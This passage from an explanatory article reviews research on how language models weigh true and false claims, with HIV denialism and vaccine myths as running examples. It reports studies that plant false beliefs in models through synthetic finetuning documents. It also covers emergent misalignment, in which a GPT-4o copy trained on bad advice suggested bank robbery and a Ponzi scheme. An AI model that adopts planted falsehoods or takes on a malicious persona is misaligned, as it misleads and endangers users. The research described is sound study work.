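False medical theories also conflict with observations. The first version of the paper tested a simple equivalent of this conflict on the 3.5-million-parameter model. In some texts, the false rule predicted 40 items, but someone then counted 50. In the correct texts, the prediction and the count were both 50.

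Adding these observations did not restore a preference for the truth. The false rule was always off by the first number in the multiplication, so the model could learn the discrepancy as another pattern. Krestnikov then added excuses to the false texts. Some used a different excuse each time, such as "in this case 5 is prime", and others repeated one standard correction. On plain problems without observations, the model preferred the correct answer in 48.2% of pairs after training with varied excuses and 49.7% after training with the standard one, about what guessing would give.

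Checks built into the problem seemed to work better. In one version, the text contained a calculation followed by its reverse. The correct rule led back to the starting number, but the false one left a remainder that changed from problem to problem. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% for ordinary coherent errors. When Krestnikov cut off the checking step, accuracy fell to 44.3%.

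In this experiment, Krestnikov only compared pairs of endings, one correct and one false. A model that can't predict the remainder spreads its probability over many possible remainders, so the correct ending can be more likely than the false one in each pair without having a larger share of the total probability. The checks may therefore have only spread the same probability over more false answers. That would still help a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer.

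Medical facts can be checked against many other facts. The claim that AZT causes AIDS, for example, conflicts with the fact that the epidemic began before patients were given the drug. A model that has learned these dates has learned a pattern that denialism doesn't fit. But denialists can explain away every conflict with the same excuse, and a repeated excuse is the easiest kind to learn. These experiments used only one check per problem, so they can't show what effect many linked medical facts would have.

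### How the truth can win without a majority

Users mostly see one answer, not the whole distribution of probabilities. For them it often matters more whether the truth is the most likely single answer than whether it has more than half of the probability. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 20% and forty false answers have 2% each. The correct answer's share is only 20%, but greedy decoding gives it every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct answer's probability is

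$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 40 \times 0.02^2} \approx 71\%$$

The majority explanation therefore overstates how much correct text is needed. The correct answer can be less common than all the false answers combined, as long as no single false answer is more common than it.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the writers' text. With greedy decoding, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly, four times the accuracy of any writer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%.

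*Transcendence* (2024) describes sampling at a low temperature as a majority vote among the sources, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. Sources that are right agree with each other because there is only one correct answer, while the rest are split among many false ones.

Image classifiers have shown the same effect on a larger scale. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels were right by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

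They then made some wrong labels more common than others, using 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Performance held up until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. A coherent doctrine also makes some wrong answers more common than others, because its followers give the same ones. Abreu and colleagues warn that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may not produce the truth.

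### From mathematics to web text

Krestnikov worked alone and experimented on formal mathematics, where every answer is plainly right or wrong. The clearest preference for the truth appeared at 86 million parameters, and the models with over a billion parameters trained on less than half of their data. None of the models went through post-training, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems. The code and the results of individual runs are public.

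The effect also looks weaker in ordinary language. Krestnikov invented a world of 50 entities governed by 15 rules and described it in sentences, half of them false. When the errors were random, the smallest model preferred the correct sentence in 57.7% of pairs, compared with 79.5% in a similar mathematics test. When the errors were coherent, it did so in 46.6%. Pair scores exaggerate any preference when errors are random, so the real effect in this world may have been very small or absent.

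The result for coherent errors held more clearly on real text. In the altered Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov sometimes replaced each name with the same false one every time it appeared. The models preferred the true version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they had no preference for the truth over a consistent substitute.

### What coherence predicts for vaccines and HIV

If coherence matters, a model trained on equal amounts of true and false text about vaccines and about HIV should learn the denialist answer about HIV more easily than any particular anti-vaccine claim. Opponents of vaccination make many claims that often conflict. For example, they blame different vaccines or ingredients for autism. HIV denialism is closer to one doctrine, since its followers share the central claim that HIV does not cause AIDS.

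Nobody has tested this prediction. The first version of Krestnikov's paper listed vaccination and anti-vaccine theories among possible subjects for future experiments, but the published experiments cover neither vaccination nor HIV denialism.

The contrast is also less clear than the prediction suggests, because how coherent HIV denialists look depends on the question. They disagree about whether the virus exists and about what makes people ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of texts name HIV as the cause of AIDS, while 20% blame recreational drugs, 20% blame AZT and 20% blame malnutrition. A model that picked the most common answer would say HIV when asked what causes AIDS. But it would say no when asked whether HIV causes AIDS, because the three denialist groups agree on that answer and make up 60% of the texts.

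Opponents of vaccines likewise disagree about what vaccines do to the body but agree that they are unsafe. Most tests of vaccine myths name one claim and ask whether it is true, which leaves little room for false answers to differ. Disagreement among activists therefore can't be the main reason chatbots reject the autism myth in those tests, although it could help chatbots answer open questions correctly.

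A proper experiment would train models on equal amounts of text about each subject. Otherwise the effect of coherence would be hard to separate from the effect of volume, because fewer accurate texts may contradict HIV denialism than contradict anti-vaccine claims, and this would make it easier to learn, as would its greater coherence. Researchers could then vary whether the denialist texts blamed one cause or several, and ask both open and yes-or-no questions. They would also have to group answers by meaning, since "poppers cause AIDS" and "AIDS comes from inhaled drugs" are the same claim.

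If a coherent doctrine did become the most common answer, counting answers could not show that it was false. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes this point about errors in datasets collected from scientific papers. Values from other papers outnumber a random error, but no purely statistical method can distinguish a repeated error from the truth once the error is in the majority. Detecting it requires either knowledge of the physics or a record of where each value came from. For a language model, the equivalent of that record would be clues in the text about who wrote it.

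## Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model that had learned which writers tend to be right could reject a false doctrine even if it appeared more often than the truth in the training data. Unreliable pages are rarely labeled as such, but they contain clues such as the site's name, the writing style and the writer's other claims. If writers who get one fact wrong tend to get others wrong too, these clues help predict the next token, so ordinary pretraining could teach a model to group writers into types. Researchers call such a type a persona, meaning a cluster of writers or characters that a model has learned to imitate as one.

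A model may answer the way the kind of person suggested by the prompt would. It may also learn more during training from pages that look reliable than from pages that don't. Experiments support both ideas, but they used general misconceptions, invented facts and bad health advice, not anti-vaccine or HIV denialist text.

### Predicting a truthful answer before it is written

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models separate truth from falsehood by learning a truthful persona. No single outlet is right about everything, but the BBC and the New York Times share many beliefs and a similar style, so a model could treat them as one type of source.

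Researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the question's activations alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. The probe did better than guessing, with a best score of about 65% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose as the model processed more of the question.

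Something in the question therefore affects whether Alpaca repeats a misconception, but it need not be a type of writer. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. The probe worked in five of the six largest categories of questions, so it wasn't relying only on the question's subject.

The next experiment tested whether truthfulness carries over from one subject to another. The researchers gave Alpaca a small amount of further training (finetuning) on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on 83 questions about other misconceptions.

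| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA, automatic grader | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human graders | Truthful on other misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

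Training a model on correct answers about some subjects improved its answers on unrelated ones, even though learning that blood type doesn't determine personality, for example, can't teach a model about the climate. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain, because training on ordinary trivia and search questions did not produce it. Training on 20% of the benchmark worked as well as training on 80%, which makes sense if the model was switching to a persona it already had.

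But the model may partly have learned the typical wording of a correct answer, a weakness of TruthfulQA that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On the other misconceptions, the rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is within the margin of error of about 11 points. The fall to 30.7% after training on false answers is much larger, so this experiment is better evidence that a habit of giving false answers spreads to other subjects than that a habit of giving true ones does.

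### Sorting writers in invented arithmetic

To connect personas to the training data, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented writers. Each arithmetic operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful ones at most 20%. Each equation began with a token naming its writer.

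In one experiment, the models saw some writers use only three of the four operators and then had to predict how they would use the fourth. When the other writers were consistently truthful or consistently untruthful, the models correctly expected a writer who had been right about three operators to be right about the fourth.

This failed when each of the other writers was right about some operators and wrong about others. The models then predicted false answers from the most truthful new writer, because the writer most similar to that new writer was wrong about the fourth operator. The training text still contained the true meaning of every operator, but no group of writers was reliably right.

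The models also computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. Probes could read the true answer from the activations in over 90% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, whether or not the named writer was truthful. Probes for an unrelated answer succeeded less than half the time. If large models work the same way, post-training only needs to change which answer a model selects, as the TruthfulQA results also suggested.

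The experiment can't explain why a model would favour the truthful group. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so the true meanings weren't inherently easier to learn. The models learned to tell the groups apart and imitate whichever one the prompt named. When a question about HIV doesn't name a group, something else must lead a chatbot to imitate doctors rather than denialists, such as the larger number of medical texts in its training data or the ratings it received in post-training.

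### From undisputed facts to disputed ones

A short calculation illustrates how a source's record on undisputed facts could settle a disputed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sources are careful and half are careless. Careful sources are right about 95% of undisputed facts and careless ones about 60%. If source A has stated four such facts correctly, the probability that it is careful is

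$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^4}{0.5 \times 0.95^4 + 0.5 \times 0.6^4} \approx 86\%$$

Source B got two facts right and two wrong, so the same calculation gives it a probability of only about 4%.

Now the two sources contradict each other on whether HIV causes AIDS. Suppose careful sources are right about this 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. Source A then has an 81.8% chance of being right and source B a 32.3% chance. Exactly one of them must be right, so, if their errors are independent, the probability that it is A is

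$$\frac{0.818 \times 0.677}{0.818 \times 0.677 + 0.182 \times 0.323} \approx 90\%$$

Each side has one text, so counting texts would give a tie. The records on other subjects decide the matter.

This only works if errors cluster in real text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as real or not. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence about misinformation, because an event labelled false may be one that the article accurately reports did not happen.

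They also worked out how much a model gains by tracking whether a text is truthful. If a share $\rho$ of texts is entirely true and the rest contain random errors, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model up to

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the next fact. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

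Even the smaller saving was enough for a small model to learn to tell true statements from false ones. It first memorised the facts, and much later began to give the correct answer a lower probability after a false statement. Both kinds of statement had the same style, so the model could recognise the false ones only by comparing them with facts it had memorised.

Llama-3-8B, a larger model trained on ordinary text, showed a similar effect. After two false sentences, it was about 4.5 times less likely than after true ones to correctly name the language a person speaks. False context therefore makes a model more likely to continue with falsehoods, even when the writing style gives no sign that the text is false.

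### Learning more from a reliable source

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether clues about a source change what a model learns from new text. They gave famous people made-up names and finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on questions and answers about the made-up names. Every definition carried one of two tags, which were random strings with no prior meaning.

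In the first stage, one tag marked reliable definitions. If a definition with this tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz described a queen. The answers always contradicted definitions with the other, unreliable tag. In the second stage, the model saw true definitions of new names under both tags, with no questions or answers to confirm them. It later answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

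The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned how to learn without a procedure designed for that purpose. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as inferring a source's reliability from training data, and cites a similar 2023 finding by Berglund and colleagues.

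A trusted tag could also mislead the model. In a variation, one tag usually marked true definitions and the other usually marked false ones. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them.

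Part of the explanation may lie in how each example changes the model's weights. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction more similar to that of the matching answers, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. The effect weakened when the researchers averaged these changes over more examples at a time, as this explanation predicts, but the model's general performance also weakened.

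The effect was fairly small, and it depended on details such as whether the famous person's name came last in the definition. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and also appeared in other models, including Llama 2.

When asked directly who a made-up name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source without learning to favour the reliable one. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

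### Formal writing and good spelling

Real pages don't carry reliability tags, but their style might serve the same purpose. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, such as birthplace and university. The two sets were written in different styles, and each appeared five times. The researchers finetuned Llama 2 on both sets, then checked which one it gave a higher probability.

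| Favoured version | Competing version | Share of comparisons won by the favoured version |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for formal text is consistent but modest, and the model still favored the less formal version about four times in ten. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. Two Chinese models had similar preferences, and in the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

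Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to invented newspapers, then added neutral text that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model came to favour the better-supported group, even for people with no supporting text. It could also learn the pattern when the only clue was whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

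The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the supporting text agreed equally often with both, and reversed it when that text agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. Formality therefore serves as a proxy for agreement with other text, and a model can learn to prefer less formal writing if formal writers are usually in the minority.

A newer test on a much larger model found that a source's reputation had little effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents asserting a false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Rewriting the documents to cite respected institutions, fictional ones or none at all made no difference to how fully the model adopted the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened adoption on some tests, but it also made the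 documents more generic, so style may not be the reason.

The results can be reconciled, because Li and colleagues gave their model two conflicting accounts, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported a single account. A source's reputation may matter mainly when a model has to choose between accounts. Agreement among 40,000 documents may also have left little for reputation to add.

Recent models rank sources when a prompt names them. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over social media users and other individuals when the two gave conflicting facts. But models also follow sources they should ignore. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen, two families of open models, shifted towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that language models struggled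 with a simple media-literacy task. It suggests including each page's web address in the training text, which would give models a clearer record of who wrote what.

### Bad medical advice and villainous characters

Striking evidence for personas comes from models that learned to give bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers to health questions. They trained other copies on wrong answers about subjects such as law and car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 mostly unrelated questions.

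The training changed the models' behavior far outside the subject they were trained on. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct advice did not behave this way. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow subject emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues had earlier found it in models trained to write insecure code.

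To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that respond to recognisable kinds of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then raised or lowered their activity. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and lowering it made the badly trained copies behave better. Another feature responded to long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

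These features suggest that GPT-4o had learned about reckless and malicious characters from its pretraining text. Imitating one of them is an easy way to produce thousands of bad answers, but it also brings in the character's other habits, such as recommending crimes. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misconduct from a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well.

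Researchers have since found similar effects in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave 1,344 responses to unrelated prompts, of which 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that earlier research reproduced the effect across model families and datasets, and examines which training examples cause it.

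More direct evidence also suggests that the characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern of activity before any bad finetuning, so the finetuning can't have created it.

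These results make it plausible that models represent careless health advice as the speech of a type of character, but they don't establish that models represent anti-vaccine writers or HIV denialists the same way. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice on request, and the finetuned models learned to give it in their own replies. A denialist who sincerely believes that AZT causes AIDS is neither a villain nor a satirist. When Wang and colleagues finetuned models on ordinary human writing, broad misconduct appeared only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

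Malice and factual error also seem to be partly separate inside the model. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire increased errors. A developer could therefore suppress the toxic persona and leave the model just as likely to repeat false claims that denialists sincerely believe.

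### Denialists who write like scientists

HIV denialism is a hard test for any explanation based on trusted sources, because some of it looks like good science and comes from credentialed researchers such as Duesberg. In Li and colleagues' experiment, scientific reports did about as well as newspapers and better than social media. If that held for real text, the style of Duesberg's paper in PubMed Central would put it at no disadvantage to a newspaper article on HIV and give it a slight advantage over a patient's accurate forum post.

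A denialist's record on undisputed facts might not show that he is unreliable either, because his papers can correctly describe how retroviruses copy themselves and when doctors first recognised AIDS. If source B in the earlier calculation had also stated four undisputed facts correctly, the two sources would be equally credible and the probability that A was right would fall from 90% to 50%. The models in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also went wrong when writers were right about some operators and wrong about others.

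If models treat PubMed Central like the reliable tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, they could learn a denialist claim more readily from a paper there than from an anonymous website. An agency's name is also a poor guide to accuracy when its pages change, as the CDC's page on autism did.

A source's name might be a better cue to its reliability than its style. A model could learn that pages by Duesberg or the Perth Group disagree with most other text about AIDS, just as Li and colleagues' model learned which fictional newspapers were supported by other text. But this depends on denialists being outnumbered. If most text about AIDS repeated their claims, the model would have to learn to distrust them from their mistakes on other subjects.

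Newer denialist text may be easier to recognise because it often comes with attacks on vaccines and germ theory that other writers contradict. Personas should therefore protect a model better against a podcast that combines all these claims than against an academic paper that is wrong only about HIV.

Slocum and colleagues' method could test this prediction. Researchers could write the same denialist argument as a journal article, a forum post and part of a broader attack on medicine, then train a separate copy of a model on each version alongside an equal amount of accurate text. If the journal article changed the model's answers most, its scientific style would be weakening the model's resistance.

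Other people's responses to a claim are another clue to whether its source is reliable, even when the claim looks respectable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fact-checking websites, which label individual claims as true or false, could help a model tell reliable writers from unreliable ones.

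## Training on text that labels a claim false

Much of what doctors, journalists and fact-checkers write about HIV denialism repeats the denialist claim to reject it. A model trained on this text may become more familiar with the claim without learning that it is false. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues finetuned models on false stories surrounded by clear warnings that they were untrue. The models then asserted the stories almost as often as models trained on the stories without warnings. None of the stories concerned vaccines or HIV. The results depended heavily on how the documents worded the denial, and web rebuttals word it in several ways.

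### Warnings before and after the story

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true, such as Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They added several sentences before and after each document saying that the events never happened and that nobody should believe the claim.

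They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim and calculated how often the answers treated the claim as true. Some questions were open-ended, some asked the model to fill a gap in a sentence, and others checked whether it was only repeating the claim.

| What the model saw | Answers treating the claim as true |
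|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, so it could interpret the warnings. But when trained on the documents, it learned the story without the warnings. Repeating a warning directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

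Training a smaller Qwen model on documents labelled as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, also raised its belief in the claims from 12.0% to over 97%. Negation Neglect occurred in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 too, so it isn't limited to one family of models.

### Where the denial stands

Average belief in the false claims fell only to 39.9% when the warnings stated the true facts, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race. Belief stayed highest for the more plausible claims.

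Denying the claim within the sentence worked much better. For two of the claims, the researchers wrote new documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. After training on many statements that Holloway was not a dentist, the model denied that he was one in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry.

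Text that denies a claim can teach a model that the claim is false and still lead it to associate the words in the claim. Pages stating that vaccines do not cause autism, for example, might lead a model to associate "vaccines" with "autism". A sentence-completion test could then overstate how far the model accepts the myth.

### Why the warnings get lost

A model can fit the documents in at least two ways. It can learn that Sheeran won, or that documents with this kind of warning describe him as winning. To test whether a model could learn the second, Mayne and colleagues trained one on the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

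In the first phase, the researchers mixed documents full of warnings with 150 questions about the claim that Vesuvius had erupted, paired with answers that denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to give such answers and to predict the documents well. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same level it reached when trained without the questions. In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued training on the documents. The model soon began to assert that Vesuvius had erupted.

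A solution that took the warnings into account therefore predicted the text just as accurately, but further training moved the model away from it. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to produce one solution rather than others that fit the text equally well. They don't know where the bias comes from, so the explanation is only partial.

### How firmly models hold planted claims

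Slocum and colleagues tested whether models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, would use a planted false claim in their reasoning, which would be more worrying than only repeating it. The 24 claims they used ranged from believable recent events to "egregious" claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

The models generally kept to the claims they had learned, except the egregious ones. They used the claims when writing code and making estimates, and defended them over four rounds of argument with another model. Belief fell only slightly when a prompt told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help a Qwen model reject the claims either. Models usually adopted a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

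Training on egregious claims had less consistent effects. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues tried warnings before Mayne and colleagues did. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and a longer one listed which parts were false. Both reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

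The two studies disagree about outlandish claims, which surely include a singer winning an Olympic sprint. Mayne and colleagues changed how they generated documents, which in their experience made models believe claims more firmly, and this may have outweighed the effect of the warnings. But both studies found that plausible claims were the hardest to correct. A reader who knows little biology might find it plausible that HIV is a harmless passenger virus, and a model may have seen few texts that directly contradict this. Labelled rebuttals may therefore protect a model less against that claim than against the famous myth that vaccines cause autism.

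Researchers could check this without training a model on any denialist claims. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability that a model gave to a false answer before training explained, on most measures, about 60% of the variation in how firmly it held the false claim afterward. Researchers could calculate the same probabilities for a list of denialist claims.

### Training on claims paired with corrections

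*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* reports almost the opposite result. The researchers argue that developers should include labelled falsehoods in finetuning, at 5–10% of the tokens, and call this "model immunization". They took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and mixed corrections of them with 30,609 accurate questions and answers.

The rejection rate for new false claims rose by about 30 percentage points, and the four models' average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones. The tendency to reject false claims therefore seems to carry over to other subjects, but not completely.

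A larger dose brought diminishing returns. One model, Mistral-7B, rejected 47.5% of false claims before training, 79.0% after a 5% dose and 85.0% after a 20% dose. At 20%, its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.4 to 55.2.

These results need replication. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the rejection test contained no true claims. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 percentage points, which is an odd coincidence. The gain on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the models did more than learn to reject every claim, although that benchmark also rewards answers that begin with a negation.

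The two results can both hold because the training text had a different form. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the model had to predict every word of documents that told the false story at length. In immunisation, training rewards the model for answering a false claim with a correction. Developers who train models on conversations usually leave the user's words out of the loss. With $m_t$ set to 0 for those words and 1 for the reply, the loss becomes

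$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If the false claim is in the user's message, the model processes it but is not trained to predict it. Mayne and colleagues trained the model to predict every word of the false story in their documents, giving each word a weight of 1 in the training loss.

Two further experiments suggest that the position of the false claim matters. In one, a short test left out of the paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and excluded it from the loss. The reply was still a complete document asserting the claim, yet the model didn't come to believe it. Perhaps the model could copy the claim from the message, so training didn't store it in the weights.

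Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, not how it ordinarily answers. But the prompt also contained the false facts, so the model could also have learned just to copy them from there. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents did less to stop the model from asserting the facts, which suggests that the conversation format also helped.

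The two studies also measured different outcomes. Mayne and colleagues asked about the claims in the training text, whereas the immunisation study used claims that were not in it. A model could become better at rejecting myths in general and still learn a particular myth from a badly worded rebuttal.

### Whether it happens in pretraining

Both experiments finetuned models that had already finished pretraining. Some AI researchers doubt that Negation Neglect occurs in pretraining, because models correctly describe Harry Potter as fiction even though they were trained on the story many times. If labels such as "novel" had no effect in training, models should describe Hogwarts as a real place.

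*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) measured how much more likely a model was to call real things "real" than to call fictional things "real". Before any finetuning, Qwen3-8B separated real things from well-known fiction such as Hogwarts almost perfectly. Finetuning on documents about a single false fact made models worse at recognising invented names they had never seen. Narrow finetuning may therefore damage a model's ability, learned in pretraining, to tell what is real.

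Mayne and colleagues replied in an online discussion that the Harry Potter example is inconclusive because many web pages directly describe it as a series of books and films, so a model can learn that it is fiction without learning from a label on the story itself. They also suspect that post-training plays a part.

One of them also described what happened when Kimi K2.5 was trained on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The documents carried no warnings, but the model sometimes mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The model had already learned about a fiction that matched the claim, and it might similarly place a new anti-vaccine claim in the familiar category of "vaccine myths". This is an anecdote, though, and the model often accepted other false claims.

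Another reason to expect a difference is that pretraining text contains many accurate accounts of the same subjects. Suppose a share $w$ of all sentences about the winner of the 100 metres appear in documents with warnings and name Sheeran, while the rest appear in ordinary documents and name Lyles. A model that doesn't use the warnings can do no better than give Sheeran a probability of $w$ every time. A model that uses them can predict the right name in both kinds of document, which lowers its average loss by up to $H(w)$ bits per sentence, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' calculation. This reduction falls from 1 bit when $w$ is 0.5 to about 0.47 when $w$ is 0.9 and to zero when $w$ is 1, where using the warnings doesn't improve predictions. Mayne and colleagues' finetuning documents about the race were close to this last case, but web text about vaccines is not, because many pages give the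 accurate account without repeating the myth as a story.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. Mayne and colleagues recall that when half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more outlandish claims was near zero. They also made a small attempt to teach a model what the warnings meant by adding documents that plainly described the labelled claims as false, but the results were mixed or negative. A proper test would require pretraining a model from scratch on labelled falsehoods about many subjects.

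### Retracted papers

Retracted papers are probably the closest natural example. A journal often leaves the paper online with a notice above it, much like the warnings in Mayne and colleagues' documents. In the same online discussion, a team member described rough early tests in which a model gave the findings of a retracted paper when asked about the paper's subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This was an informal remark from memory, without published figures.

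A model might correctly report that Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was retracted and still draw on it when a parent asks about early signs of autism. But the team warned that retracted papers are poorly suited to experiments, since the training text may also contain articles about the retraction and copies of the paper without the retraction notice. Wakefield's paper is an extreme case because so many people have written about why it was wrong.

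Published evidence suggests that models often fail to identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%.

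All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, so they had learned something about retractions. They also very rarely described a sound paper as retracted. But their explanations of real retractions were usually wrong, and when they missed one, they often answered that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

Models did much better when they could read the label. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when the models received the full text, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. This matches the gap in Mayne and colleagues' experiment between reading a warning and learning from it. However, Thelwall asked about the papers' status, not whether their findings were true, so the result doesn't directly test Negation Neglect.

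### Changing what the model learns from a document

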